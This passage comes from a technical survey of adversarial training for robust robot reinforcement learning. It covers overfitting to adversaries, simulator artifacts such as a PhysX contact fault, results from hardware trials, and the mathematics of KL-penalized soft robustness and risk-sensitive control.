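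The final program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it had not cycled. Its training data included games from every round, which probably prevented forgetting. But it had overfitted to that series of opponents. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against it, after training with less than 5% of the program's training compute. In those games the program examined 512 positions per move, well above the level needed for superhuman play. The attack worked less well when the program searched further.

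The new adversary still won by building a ring, with the stones arranged differently. Human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the program's defense against the earlier ones did not transfer to the new one. Each adversary in the series had also started from the previous one's weights, so the nine rounds may have provided less variety than nine independent adversaries would have.

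In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a protagonist to steer two simulated wind turbines while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. One method, which they call an arms race, trains each new protagonist only against the latest adversary. Another trains it against adversaries drawn at random from all previous ones. They then tested every protagonist against every adversary from the same method. In the arms race, the protagonist from round 6 had forgotten how to handle ordinary sensor noise, and the one from round 9 had forgotten how to run the turbines with correct readings.

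Despite this, the arms race also produced the most robust protagonist. The researchers picked the best protagonist and adversary from each method and played them against one another, so every protagonist faced opponents it had not trained against. Even against its worst opponent, the arms-race protagonist produced about 8% more power than turbines without coordinated steering, while a protagonist trained on ordinary noise lost 39%. The method that kept all the old adversaries did not win, although the wind game might suggest it should. But the researchers warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, and nobody trained a fresh adversary against the winner.

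### Tests against unseen adversaries

Kazari and Dán (2026) ran the largest recent test of overfitting across methods in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*. In their setting, an adversary takes over one member of a team, and the remaining members are the protagonists. They tested each method against its own training adversaries, the other methods' training adversaries, and three that no method had trained against. Two of the unseen adversaries, DYN-1 and DYN-2, give up some damage to make their behavior look normal, and DYN-2 does so more strongly. The third, ACT, only tries to lower the team's reward.

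The table gives the percentage of battles won by a team of five in the video game StarCraft II. Gen-Maxmin is the method of Liu and colleagues in which the adversary learns faster than the protagonist.

| Method | No attack | Own adversary | ACT | DYN-1 | DYN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 96 | – | 0 | 10 | 38 |
| RAP | 94 | 58 | 20 | 21 | 74 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98 | 64 | 22 | 12 | 57 |
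| BATPAL (Kazari and Dán) | 98 | 55 to 70 | 72 | 52 | 71 |

RAP and Gen-Maxmin won about 60% of battles against their own adversaries and about 20% against ACT. Gen-Maxmin won only 1% against RAP's adversary. So training a skilled adversary, as Gen-Maxmin does, doesn't prevent overfitting. Gen-Maxmin also did better against its own adversary than against the three unseen ones in the other three environments. RAP overfit less consistently. In a larger StarCraft battle, it won 84% against its own adversary and 78% to 83% against the unseen ones.

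BATPAL sorts possible adversaries into four bands by how much they lower an ordinary team's return, and trains a team against the worst adversary it can find in each band. The team also estimates from past observations which band its adversary is in. Vinitsky and colleagues had noted that their own protagonists couldn't identify an adversary because they had no memory. In the wind game, a robot that could sense the wind before choosing its posture would earn close to 10 instead of 6. Kazari and Dán's results also suggest that identifying the adversary helps, since the win rate against ACT fell from 72% to 33% without the estimate.

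Kazari and Dán also replaced BATPAL's adversaries with four fixed ones, chosen to be diverse. The win rate fell to 42% against ACT and to 14% against DYN-1. They conclude that diversity is necessary but not sufficient. However, the comparison changes more than the choice of adversaries, because the fixed ones no longer learned and the team could adapt to them without their adapting back.

Evidence from single robots is harder to interpret. In their large 2026 test, Andam and colleagues attacked two kinds of protagonists that had each trained against one learned adversary. On Hopper, both were most robust against the type of attacker they had trained with. The protagonist trained with Zhang and colleagues' adversary earned at least 1,452 against 600 new attackers of that type, but 869 and 896 against the strongest attackers of the two other types. The corresponding figures for the protagonist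 trained with PA-AD were 856 against its own type and 614 and 772 against the others. Overfitting to a type of adversary would produce this pattern, but it didn't hold on HalfCheetah, where both protagonists were weakest against attackers of Zhang and colleagues' type.

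## Overfitting to the simulator

A protagonist that withstands many different adversaries can still fail on a real robot, because it and the adversaries all trained in the same simulator. Either agent can learn to exploit simulator artifacts, which are behaviors of the simulator or its interface that the real system lacks, such as a contact force that launches a resting object.

If the adversary exploits a simulator artifact, the protagonist prepares for disturbances that cannot happen on the real robot, and may become conservative or learn nothing. The protagonist can also exploit an artifact, and its policy then looks robust in simulation but loses the artifact's protection on the real robot. The frozen-protagonist test doesn't detect the second problem, because the fresh adversary trains in the same simulator, where the artifact still protects the protagonist.

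### Clipping the sum of two actions

The appendix of *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* describes a loophole for the protagonist. Let $a$ be the protagonist's motor command and $b$ the action that a RAP adversary adds to it. Simulated motors accept commands from −1 to 1, and code usually clips anything outside that range to the nearest limit. The protagonist samples its commands from a normal distribution, so its raw output can be any number. The designer can clip the sum or clip each action separately:

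$$\tilde a = \mathrm{clip}(a + b,\, -1,\, 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde a = \mathrm{clip}(a,\, -1,\, 1) + \mathrm{clip}(b,\, -0.25,\, 0.25)$$

Vinitsky and colleagues chose separate clipping. If they clipped the sum, they explain, the protagonist could cancel the adversary by always keeping its action at the limit. Some examples show when this works:

| Protagonist's output | Adversary's action | Motor command, sum clipped | Motor command, clipped separately |
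|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

An output of exactly 1 cancels only adversary actions that push past the limit. An output of 1.25 or more cancels every action the adversary can take, and the protagonist can produce such an output if the code clips only the sum. The protagonist then loses fine control, since each motor always runs at full power in one direction or the other, but the adversary has no effect on it.

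On a real robot, this defense works against small errors in the command signal, because a real motor also has a limit and a large enough command stays above it despite the errors. But RAP's adversary represents unknown changes in the dynamics, such as a heavier leg, and a command of 1.25 doesn't remove their effect.

Separate clipping lets the motor receive a command of 1.25. If the physics engine enforces its own limit of 1, it clips the command again, and the adversary's outward actions have no effect while its inward ones still work. A designer can check for this cancellation by logging the average size of $\tilde a - \mathrm{clip}(a, -1, 1)$. If it is near zero while the adversary uses its whole budget, the protagonist is probably using the limit to cancel the adversary's actions. Vinitsky and colleagues use the example to justify a design choice, so it doesn't show how often a protagonist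 would learn to do this.

### Agents that exploit the physics

The best-known case of agents exploiting a physics engine comes from a hide-and-seek game that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2019. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and ride them over the hiders' walls, because the game let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. This is an anecdote about simple figures in a game, and it doesn't show how often robot policies exploit their simulators.

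*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) reports a related problem with simulated objects that have hinges or sliding parts. Agents trained with PPO sometimes completed the task even though the object's physics was implausible. A high return in such a simulator therefore shows that the task is learnable there, but is weak evidence that the policy would work on a real object. No adversary disturbed these agents, but a protagonist under attack can also rely on implausible physics to succeed, and the attacks give it an additional incentive to do so.

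### Disturbances that nothing real could produce

Limiting a disturbance's size is not enough to make it realistic. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained adversaries against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Without further restrictions, the adversaries learned to jump between the largest positive and negative values, a pattern called bang-bang. The robot's real estimation errors don't oscillate like this, so a protagonist trained against such jumps learns to counter a pattern it will never encounter.

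The rules that end an episode can also distort what the adversary learns. The standard version of Hopper ends the episode when the torso leans by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If Hopper earns 3 points per step, an adversary that tips it past that angle at step 300 of 1,000 lowers its return by 2,100 points, even if a real robot could have recovered.

Shi and colleagues found the opposite distortion. They rewarded one adversary with the negative of the robot's walking reward, as in a zero-sum game, and it never learned to make the robot fall. A fall gave the robot zero reward and bad walking gave it a negative one, so the adversary gained more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. The adversary learned to make the robot fall once they penalized it for every step the robot stayed up and rewarded it for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors.

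Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, made an early attempt, in 2017, to keep disturbances physically plausible. At randomly chosen steps, their method shifts the robot's state by

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \nabla_s \|\mu(s)\|^2$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average motor command in state $s$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The shift moves the robot toward states where the policy issues larger commands, which can destabilize it. The method then projects the result back into the set of valid states. A second version disturbs physical parameters such as mass and friction, and keeps them between 0.5 and 1.5 times their nominal values.

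These safeguards check one step at a time, so they can allow an impossible jump between two valid states. For example, changing the speed of a 5-kilogram body by 0.5 meters per second within 8 milliseconds takes a force of more than 300 newtons. The method also redraws the parameters at each step it disturbs, so the robot's mass can jump between steps, as it can under a rectangular adversary.

In simulation, Mandlekar and colleagues found that agents trained on adversarial disturbances handled changes in mass and friction better than ordinary agents. Agents trained on random parameter changes also did better, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the adversarial training added much. They compared the best of 15 agents per method and left tests on a real robot to future work.

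A force that looks unnatural may still have the same effect as a real error. The RARL adversary lifts Hopper's foot at each landing, which no wind would do, but the lift reduces the foot's grip, as a slippery floor would. The designer therefore has to ask whether some real error could have the same effect as the adversary's force over the same sequence of steps.

### A can that flies out of its basket

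Faults in the physics engine are harder to anticipate. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one in RoboTwin, a benchmark for robot arms that runs on the PhysX engine. In one episode of a task where the robot places a can in a basket, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 meters per second within a single 4-millisecond step, while the can was inside the basket and no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

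The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's distance calculation, which treated triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimeters as having no area. PhysX therefore calculated an overlap of about 2 centimeters between the can and the basket's thin wall, although they were not touching, and removed the whole overlap in one step. With a smaller threshold, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, up from 89, and no can or bowl flew out. The repaired engine ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine ranked a different model first.

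Zhou and colleagues audited benchmarks and trained no adversary. But an adversary that could nudge the can toward the wall could use the engine fault to create a disturbance of several meters per second, and the protagonist might learn to avoid thin-walled baskets. There seems to be no published case of a disturbance adversary winning through such a fault, so the danger is an inference from what the engine does and from what agents have exploited elsewhere.

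### Running both agents in a second simulator

Physics engines handle contact differently, so one engine's faults may be absent from another. The designer can freeze both agents, run them in a second engine, and compare the returns with and without the disturbance. If the return without the disturbance stays the same but the adversary's damage disappears, the adversary probably relied on an artifact of the first engine. If the damage grows instead, the protagonist's defense probably relied on one.

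Zhou and colleagues show how much physics engines can differ. They placed the can in its basket at 300 similar poses, without a robot. In PhysX, the can flew out in 91% of these poses, compared with 5% in a second engine, MuJoCo. When they shortened the time over which MuJoCo removes an overlap from 20 to 8 milliseconds, the MuJoCo figure rose to 42%. The independence of a second simulator therefore depends on its settings.

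Testing a policy in a second simulator may also miss overfitting if the test leaves out part of the task. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* moved a policy for grasping mugs by the handle from PhysX to another engine, Newton, in 2026. To keep the contact stable, the researchers simplified the shapes of the fingers and the handle, and standardized the lift after the grasp. The test covers how the hand approaches and closes, but it wouldn't catch a policy that relied on a simulator artifact during the lift.

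A failure in the second simulator also doesn't prove that the policy exploited the first. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) points out that measurements used to calibrate one simulator to a robot may not suit another, so the second may be badly calibrated. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained a neural network on 6 million recorded transitions to imitate physics, and the network predicted held-out data well. Yet a walking policy fell in 15.5% of episodes inside it and tracked commands only 31% as well as in the physics engine. After the network received twice as much training, the policy fell in 26.6% of episodes. The same policy walked inside an earlier learned simulator whose predictions were less accurate.

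### Shortening the time step

A simulator advances in small jumps, and a stiff contact can gain energy if the jumps are too long. Suppose a foot of mass $m$ touches the ground and the simulator treats the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$. With $x$ for the displacement from rest and $v$ for the speed, a simple simulator computes

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \frac{k}{m}\, x_t\, \Delta t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}\, \Delta t$$

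The simulated contact is stable only if $\Delta t \sqrt{k/m} < 2$. With a mass of $m = 5$ kilograms and a stiffness of $k = 500{,}000$ newtons per meter, the left side is 0.63 for a 2-millisecond step and 2.53 for an 8-millisecond step. At 8 milliseconds, the bounce eventually grows about fourfold at every step, and either agent could exploit the added energy. Modern engines handle contact more carefully, but if results change when the physics step gets shorter, the policy still depends on the numerics.

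The physics step is usually shorter than the control step, the interval between the policy's commands. The designer should halve only the physics step and hold the adversary's force for the same length of time as before. Otherwise the adversary can change the force's direction twice as often, and the check can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the smaller physics step.

Judging by the figures for the can, this check would probably have caught the false contact. Removing a 21.5-millimeter overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second. With a 1-millisecond step, the speed would be 21.5 meters per second, unless the engine capped it. This conclusion rests on arithmetic, as Zhou and colleagues didn't rerun their episodes with other time steps. The check seems to be untested on adversarially trained policies.

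### Limits on rate and bandwidth

The limit $L$ on how fast a disturbance may change, introduced in the discussion of strength, also rules out bang-bang patterns. Shi and colleagues let each disturbance change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a full swing from one extreme to the other takes 0.4 seconds. They also penalized large weights in the adversary's network, which keeps similar states from producing very different disturbances.

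A bandwidth limit restricts how quickly the disturbance may oscillate. One way to impose it is to pass the adversary's chosen force $u_t$ through a filter:

$$f_t = (1-\beta)\, f_{t-1} + \beta\, u_t, \qquad \beta = 1 - e^{-2\pi f_c \Delta t}$$

Here $f_c$ is the cutoff frequency and $\Delta t$ is the control step. With a cutoff of 5 hertz and steps of 8 milliseconds, $\beta$ is about 0.22. A steady push of 5 newtons passes through at full strength, while a force that flips between 5 and −5 newtons at every step shrinks to about 0.6 newtons. The right cutoff depends on the source of the disturbance. Wind gusts change slowly, but collisions are sudden, so a filter that removes every sudden force leaves the robot unprepared for them.

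An adversary that acts slowly can still be effective. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated ANYmal using joysticks. They gave their adversary the same limited view and only five actions per second. Three volunteers succeeded within the five minutes allowed. The best volunteer took 4.0 seconds on average to topple the robot, and the adversary took 1.38 seconds.

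### Trials on real robots

The most direct way to check whether an attack overfits to the simulator is to repeat it on the real robot. Shi and colleagues attacked a controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. Their adversary chose the walking commands and falsified the robot's estimate of its tilt and heading. It could topple the robot with errors of up to 3 degrees but not 2, both in simulation and on hardware. Motion capture showed that the robot's estimate can be off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the errors used in the attack are about as large as real ones.

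Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting a learned adversary that could also push the feet. The new controller withstood new attacks with errors of up to 5 degrees, again in both settings. This is the best evidence that a learned attack on a legged robot can be more than a simulator artifact, but it is close to anecdotal because they report each hardware result as a fall or no fall, without the number of attempts. They left pushes out of the hardware attacks because they couldn't reproduce them accurately, so that part of the adversary is untested on the robot.

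Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, report hardware results for adversarial training. Their adversary disturbed the sensor readings and actions of a Unitree G1 humanoid. They limited its disturbances to the ranges used for domain randomization, smoothed its output as Shi and colleagues had, and penalized it for every step it disturbed. Each policy then crossed each kind of terrain 20 times.

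| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all terrains, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the domain-randomized policy in 64. The difference on grass is only three runs and could easily be due to chance. The trials also don't show how much the realistic limits on the adversary helped, because no policy trained against an unrestricted adversary was tested. In simulation, the learned adversary made the domain-randomized policy fail every time, yet on hardware that policy still crossed most terrains. A worst case in simulation can therefore overstate the danger even when the adversary stays within plausible ranges.

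Manipulation policies trained without an adversary can also do worse on real robots than in simulation. *DEXTERA* (2026) tested three kinds of policy on six combinations of task and robot. Policies trained only in simulation succeeded 62.4% of the time in simulation and 29.2% on the real robots. Adding real data to the training raised the real success rate to 61.9%. For one policy that closes a laptop, adding real data lowered the simulated success rate from 80% to 46% but raised the real one from 65% to 80%, so choosing between the two versions by simulated score would have picked the one that did worse on the real robot.

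Hardware trials can also show which disturbances an adversary should be able to apply. *PGDG* (2026) ran 40 real trials per task with two-armed robots and found that most failures happened because objects slipped. It attributes the slipping mainly to friction and to the cardboard, which gives way under pressure but is rigid in the simulator. An adversary that only pushes the arms would not produce these failures, but one that lowers the friction at the fingers might.

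## Penalizing divergence instead of capping it

Hardware trials can show which disturbances an adversary should produce, but the designer still has to decide how strong they may be. Under a cap, such as a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary may use any transition probabilities inside the radius without penalty and none outside it. Nobody knows a real robot's dynamics well enough to explain why a divergence of 0.099 should carry no penalty and one of 0.101 should be impossible. Soft robustness instead lets the adversary move the probabilities any distance from their nominal values, with a penalty of λ for each unit of divergence.

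When the divergence is KL, the adversary's best choice has an exact formula, so a designer can in principle compute the worst case without training a second agent.

### The worst case for a single step

Let $P$ be the nominal distribution of the next state and $V$ the value of arriving there. The adversary picks another distribution $Q$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

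Lowering the first term means making bad states likelier, which raises the second. The minimum, called the soft value here, and the distribution that reaches it are

$$\min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big], \qquad Q^*(s') = \frac{P(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-V/\lambda}]}$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting the formula for $Q^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every $Q$,

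$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on $Q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary does best by choosing $Q = Q^*$.

Suppose a robot's next move leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The move's nominal value is 9.

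| Price λ | Chance of the bad outcome under $Q^*$ | Average outcome under $Q^*$ | Penalty | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 8.8 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 45% | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If the robot could instead have a guaranteed 8, it would take the risk at λ = 50 but refuse it at λ = 5. As λ grows, the soft value approaches the nominal 9, and as λ shrinks to zero, it approaches 0, the worst possible outcome. When λ is large, the soft value is roughly the nominal value minus the variance of $V$ divided by 2λ. The variance here is 9, so the approximation gives 8.91 at λ = 50, which is nearly exact, but 8.1 at λ = 5, which is too high.

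The soft value includes the penalty, so it isn't a return the robot would earn in any environment. At λ = 5, the robot earns 5.5 on average under the worst distribution, and the other 2 points are the adversary's payment. The soft value does provide a guarantee, though. Since it is the minimum over all $Q$, every distribution satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \ge -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

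For example, if the real chance of the bad outcome is 20%, the KL divergence from the nominal model is 0.044. At λ = 5, the guarantee is then 7.3, and the robot actually earns 8. This guarantee covers every distribution with a finite KL divergence from the nominal model and weakens as the divergence grows, whereas a capped worst case gives the same guarantee everywhere inside the radius and none outside it.

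### From one step to a whole episode

In a Markov decision process, the same calculation applies at every step. With $P_0$ for the nominal transition function, the soft Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \gamma\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big] \Big\}$$

This method differs from ordinary dynamic programming only in using an exponential average over next states instead of a plain one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* that repeated updates of this kind converge to the best achievable soft value, for KL and for a wide family of other divergences.

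On the narrow bridge, the robot gets a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for falling, with a 1% chance of slipping at each of the ten steps. Crossing has a nominal value of 8.1, but the recursion gives it a soft value of 0.9 at λ = 5, so the robot takes the detour, which has a reward of 4. Crossing becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 7.7.

The adversary also disturbs the robot more at the end of the bridge than at the start. At λ = 5, it raises the slip probability from 1% to 9% at the first step and to 36% at the last. A robot one step from the far side loses 20 points by falling, whereas a robot at the start loses only about 11 because the rest of its walk is already dangerous. With a per-step cap, a designer would have to set these differences by hand.

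### Robustness as risk aversion

On the bridge, the soft value depends only on the total chance of crossing, which is 90%, and not on how the risk is divided among the steps. Without discounting, this holds generally. The steps of the recursion combine into a single formula for the undiscounted return $R$:

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-R/\lambda}\big]$$

The expectation uses only the nominal model, so a controller that maximizes this quantity faces no adversary. It gives more weight to low returns than to high ones, an approach called risk-sensitive control.

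*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proves that the divergence-penalized robust problem and the risk-sensitive problem have the same optimal action in every state, whatever the costs and probabilities, when the controller minimizes cost over a finite number of steps. (The paper gives the risk parameter itself as the weight on the divergence, but the identity needs its reciprocal.) This is useful because robust policies are often too conservative or hard to compute, while efficient methods exist for risk-sensitive ones.

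Osogami also matches a capped adversary with a measure of risk. If the adversary may multiply the probability of any next state by at most $1/\alpha$, the worst case is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, recomputed at every step. In the example with values 10 and 0, $\alpha = 0.5$ doubles the chance of the bad outcome and gives a value of 8, while $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the bad outcome certain. Small values of $\alpha$ make the controller ignore good outcomes, so Osogami proposes a more flexible family of caps.

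Discounting complicates the match with exponential utility. The soft Bellman equation discounts the penalty together with the rewards, so the penalty for a disturbance 100 steps from now is as large, relative to the rewards at stake then, as the penalty for one today. The exponential average of the whole discounted return would keep the penalty fixed while the rewards shrink. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a disturbance at step 100 would then be almost three times as large, relative to the disturbance's effect, as the penalty for one today.

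*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) therefore applies the risk measure again at each step, which restores the equivalence with discounting. Its theorem covers every convex risk measure, meaning one where better outcomes are never riskier, adding $m$ to every outcome lowers the risk by exactly $m$, and a mixture is never riskier than the average of its parts. Each such measure corresponds to a penalty on the adversary. The ordinary capped problem is the case where the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it. All these problems have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

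This equivalence allows robust training without an adversary, but it also means that the controller treats uncertainty about the model and aversion to risk identically. At λ = 5, the robot takes the detour even if someone has measured the slip probability on the real bridge as exactly 1%.

### How the penalty differs from a cap

In a single step, a cap and a penalty are two views of the same problem. The capped value equals the best soft value over all prices, after subtracting the price of the radius $\delta$:

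$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[V] = \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\delta \Big\}$$

With a radius of 0.41, the best λ in the earlier example is about 5, and the capped adversary makes the bad outcome happen 45% of the time, as the penalized one does at λ = 5. But this λ matches the radius only in a state where 10 points are at stake. The next table varies the number of points at stake and keeps the nominal slip probability at 10%.

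| Points lost in a slip | Slip probability under a KL cap of 0.41 | Slip probability under a penalty with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 12% |
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 20 | 45% | 86% |

The capped adversary uses its whole radius everywhere because it isn't penalized for doing so. If the robot takes 1,000 steps on ground where a slip loses 0.1 points, the capped adversary removes about 35 points by making harmless slips more frequent, while the penalized one removes less than 1. Where a slip loses many points, the penalized adversary does more damage than the capped one. A designer who switches from a cap to a penalty to make the robot less conservative may therefore find that it won't cross the bridge.

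Neither pattern looks much like a real modeling error. A slippery floor is equally slippery where slips are harmless and where they are ruinous. The penalized adversary is also still rectangular, so when the penalty is small it can change the robot arm's load between swings.

To imitate the cap with a penalty, the designer would need a different λ in each state, proportional to the loss at stake there. In the table, a radius of 0.41 always corresponds to a λ of half the loss. Yang and colleagues prove a weaker connection for whole problems. For every radius, a single λ gives the same optimal value from a given starting distribution, and every λ has a matching radius. The two optimal policies may still act differently.

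The penalty coefficient λ is measured in points of reward, so rescaling the rewards changes its effect. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 100, the example's outcomes become 1,000 and 0, and a λ of 5 now acts as 0.05 did before, making the bad outcome practically certain. The radius needs no adjustment because it measures only probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning code often divides rewards by a running estimate of their size. If the penalty isn't scaled the same way, its strength relative to the rewards drifts during training even though λ is fixed.

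By contrast, changing the length of a step affects the adversary's strength under a cap but not under a penalty without discounting, because KL divergences add up along a path and the penalty applies to their total. At λ = 10, the adversary makes the robot fall off the bridge 44% of the time, whether the crossing takes ten steps with a 1% risk each or one step with the same total risk of 9.6%. With a KL cap of 0.1 per step, the adversary can raise the fall probability to 57% over ten steps but only to 25% in one, because it can use the full 0.1 at every step.

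Yang and colleagues prefer the penalty for a computational reason. Solving the capped problem through the formula above requires searching over λ, and as λ approaches zero the gradients can grow without limit, so stochastic gradient methods lose their usual convergence guarantee. Fixing λ keeps the gradients bounded. Their method also stores only a few numbers per state and action instead of a whole transition model. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is tens of thousands of numbers instead of 10 million.

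### Events that the nominal model rules out

A KL penalty, like a KL radius, limits the adversary to events that the nominal model can produce, because $Q^*$ only rescales the nominal probabilities. If the nominal model leaves out a relevant accident, lowering λ will not add it.

In a deterministic simulator, the soft value equals the nominal value for every λ, so the designer has to add randomness first. Suppose the spot where Hopper's foot lands follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting that distribution by a distance $d$ costs

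$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\lambda\, d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 2 centimeters and λ = 5, the penalty is 2.5 points for a shift of 2 centimeters and 22.5 points for a shift of 6 centimeters. Halving the noise to 1 centimeter quadruples both penalties. The adversary's strength therefore depends on the simulator's noise as much as on λ, and reducing the noise to make training easier also weakens the adversary.

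The squared distance links this penalty to $H_\infty$ control, which also weighs squared disturbances against squared errors. It also explains why some prices are too low to give a meaningful game. Let the value fall with the square of the landing error $x$, so that $V = -kx^2$. The soft value contains the nominal average of $e^{kx^2/\lambda}$, which is infinite unless

$$\lambda > 2k\sigma^2$$

With σ = 2 centimeters and a loss of 1 point per square centimeter, the threshold for the penalty weight is 8. Below it, the adversary's gain from large errors exceeds the penalty, however large the errors get. If the simulator's return has a lower limit, the soft value stays finite, but the adversary may then drive the return down to that limit.

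### Estimating the worst case from samples

The formula asks for an expectation under the nominal model, and a simulator supplies samples from it. This makes soft robustness look easy to add to an ordinary algorithm, but the logarithm stands outside the expectation. An algorithm that observes one next state $s'$ and inserts it into the formula computes

$$-\lambda \ln e^{-V(s')/\lambda} = V(s')$$

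Averaged over many visits, this gives the ordinary nominal value, so the robustness is lost. Using more samples per step reduces the error, but the estimate is still too optimistic on average.

The problem is worst when λ is small, because rare events then determine the value. If the bad outcome in the earlier example has a nominal probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the soft value is 6.9 at λ = 1 and 9.99 at λ = 50. An algorithm that draws 1,000 next states has a 37% chance of never sampling the bad outcome, in which case it estimates 10 for either λ. This error is harmless at λ = 50 but exceeds 3 points at λ = 1.

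Zhang, Hu and Li avoid the logarithm during learning. They define

$$Z(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\big]$$

which is a plain average, so that a function approximator can learn it by regression on recorded transitions. The algorithm takes the logarithm only afterwards, when it recovers the value of an action as $r(s,a) - \gamma\lambda\ln Z(s,a)$.

This removes the bias from the logarithm but not the difficulty of small prices. The bound that Zhang, Hu and Li prove on the final policy's loss contains the factor

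$$\lambda\, e^{1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is about 270 at λ = 100, about 220,000 at λ = 10, and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ at λ = 1. It rises slowly above λ = 100, so the theory supports setting λ near $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return. The very large upper bounds at small λ may be a poor guide to actual errors. Zhang, Hu and Li don't know whether the exponential comes from the problem or from their proof, but they point to results in similar settings that suggest it comes from the problem.

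Numerical precision is also a limit, because at λ = 1, $Z$ can be as small as $e^{-100}$ (about $4 \times 10^{-44}$), and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$.

Policy gradients have the same problem. Zhang, Hu and Li derive the gradient of the soft value and prove that, for problems small enough to write as a table, following the exact gradient leads to the best policy, provided that every state has some chance of being visited. But the gradient is an average over episodes under the worst-case transitions, while the simulator generates episodes under the nominal ones. Reweighting the samples by $e^{-V/\lambda}$ corrects the mismatch in principle. In the example with a 0.1% risk and λ = 1, however, about 96% of the weight falls on one sample in a thousand, so a batch of 1,000 samples provides little more information than a single sample. This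 is one reason to train a penalized adversary, which makes the bad outcomes frequent during training.

### Other divergences

The KL divergence belongs to a family that researchers write as

$$D_\varphi(Q, P) = \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{Q(s')}{P(s')}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1) = 0$. (Some papers write $f$ for $\varphi$.) Choosing $\varphi(t) = t \ln t$ gives KL, $\varphi(t) = |t-1|/2$ gives total variation, and $\varphi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. A problem that penalizes the adversary by any of these is a φ-regularized robust MDP.

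The same λ has a different effect for each of them. The table uses the earlier step, which is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Each cell gives the worst-case chance of the bad outcome and then the soft value.

| Price λ | KL | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12%, 8.9 | 11%, 9.0 | 10%, 9.0 |
| 5 | 45%, 7.5 | 19%, 8.6 | 100%, 4.5 |
| 1 | nearly 100%, 2.3 | 55%, 6.8 | 100%, 0.9 |

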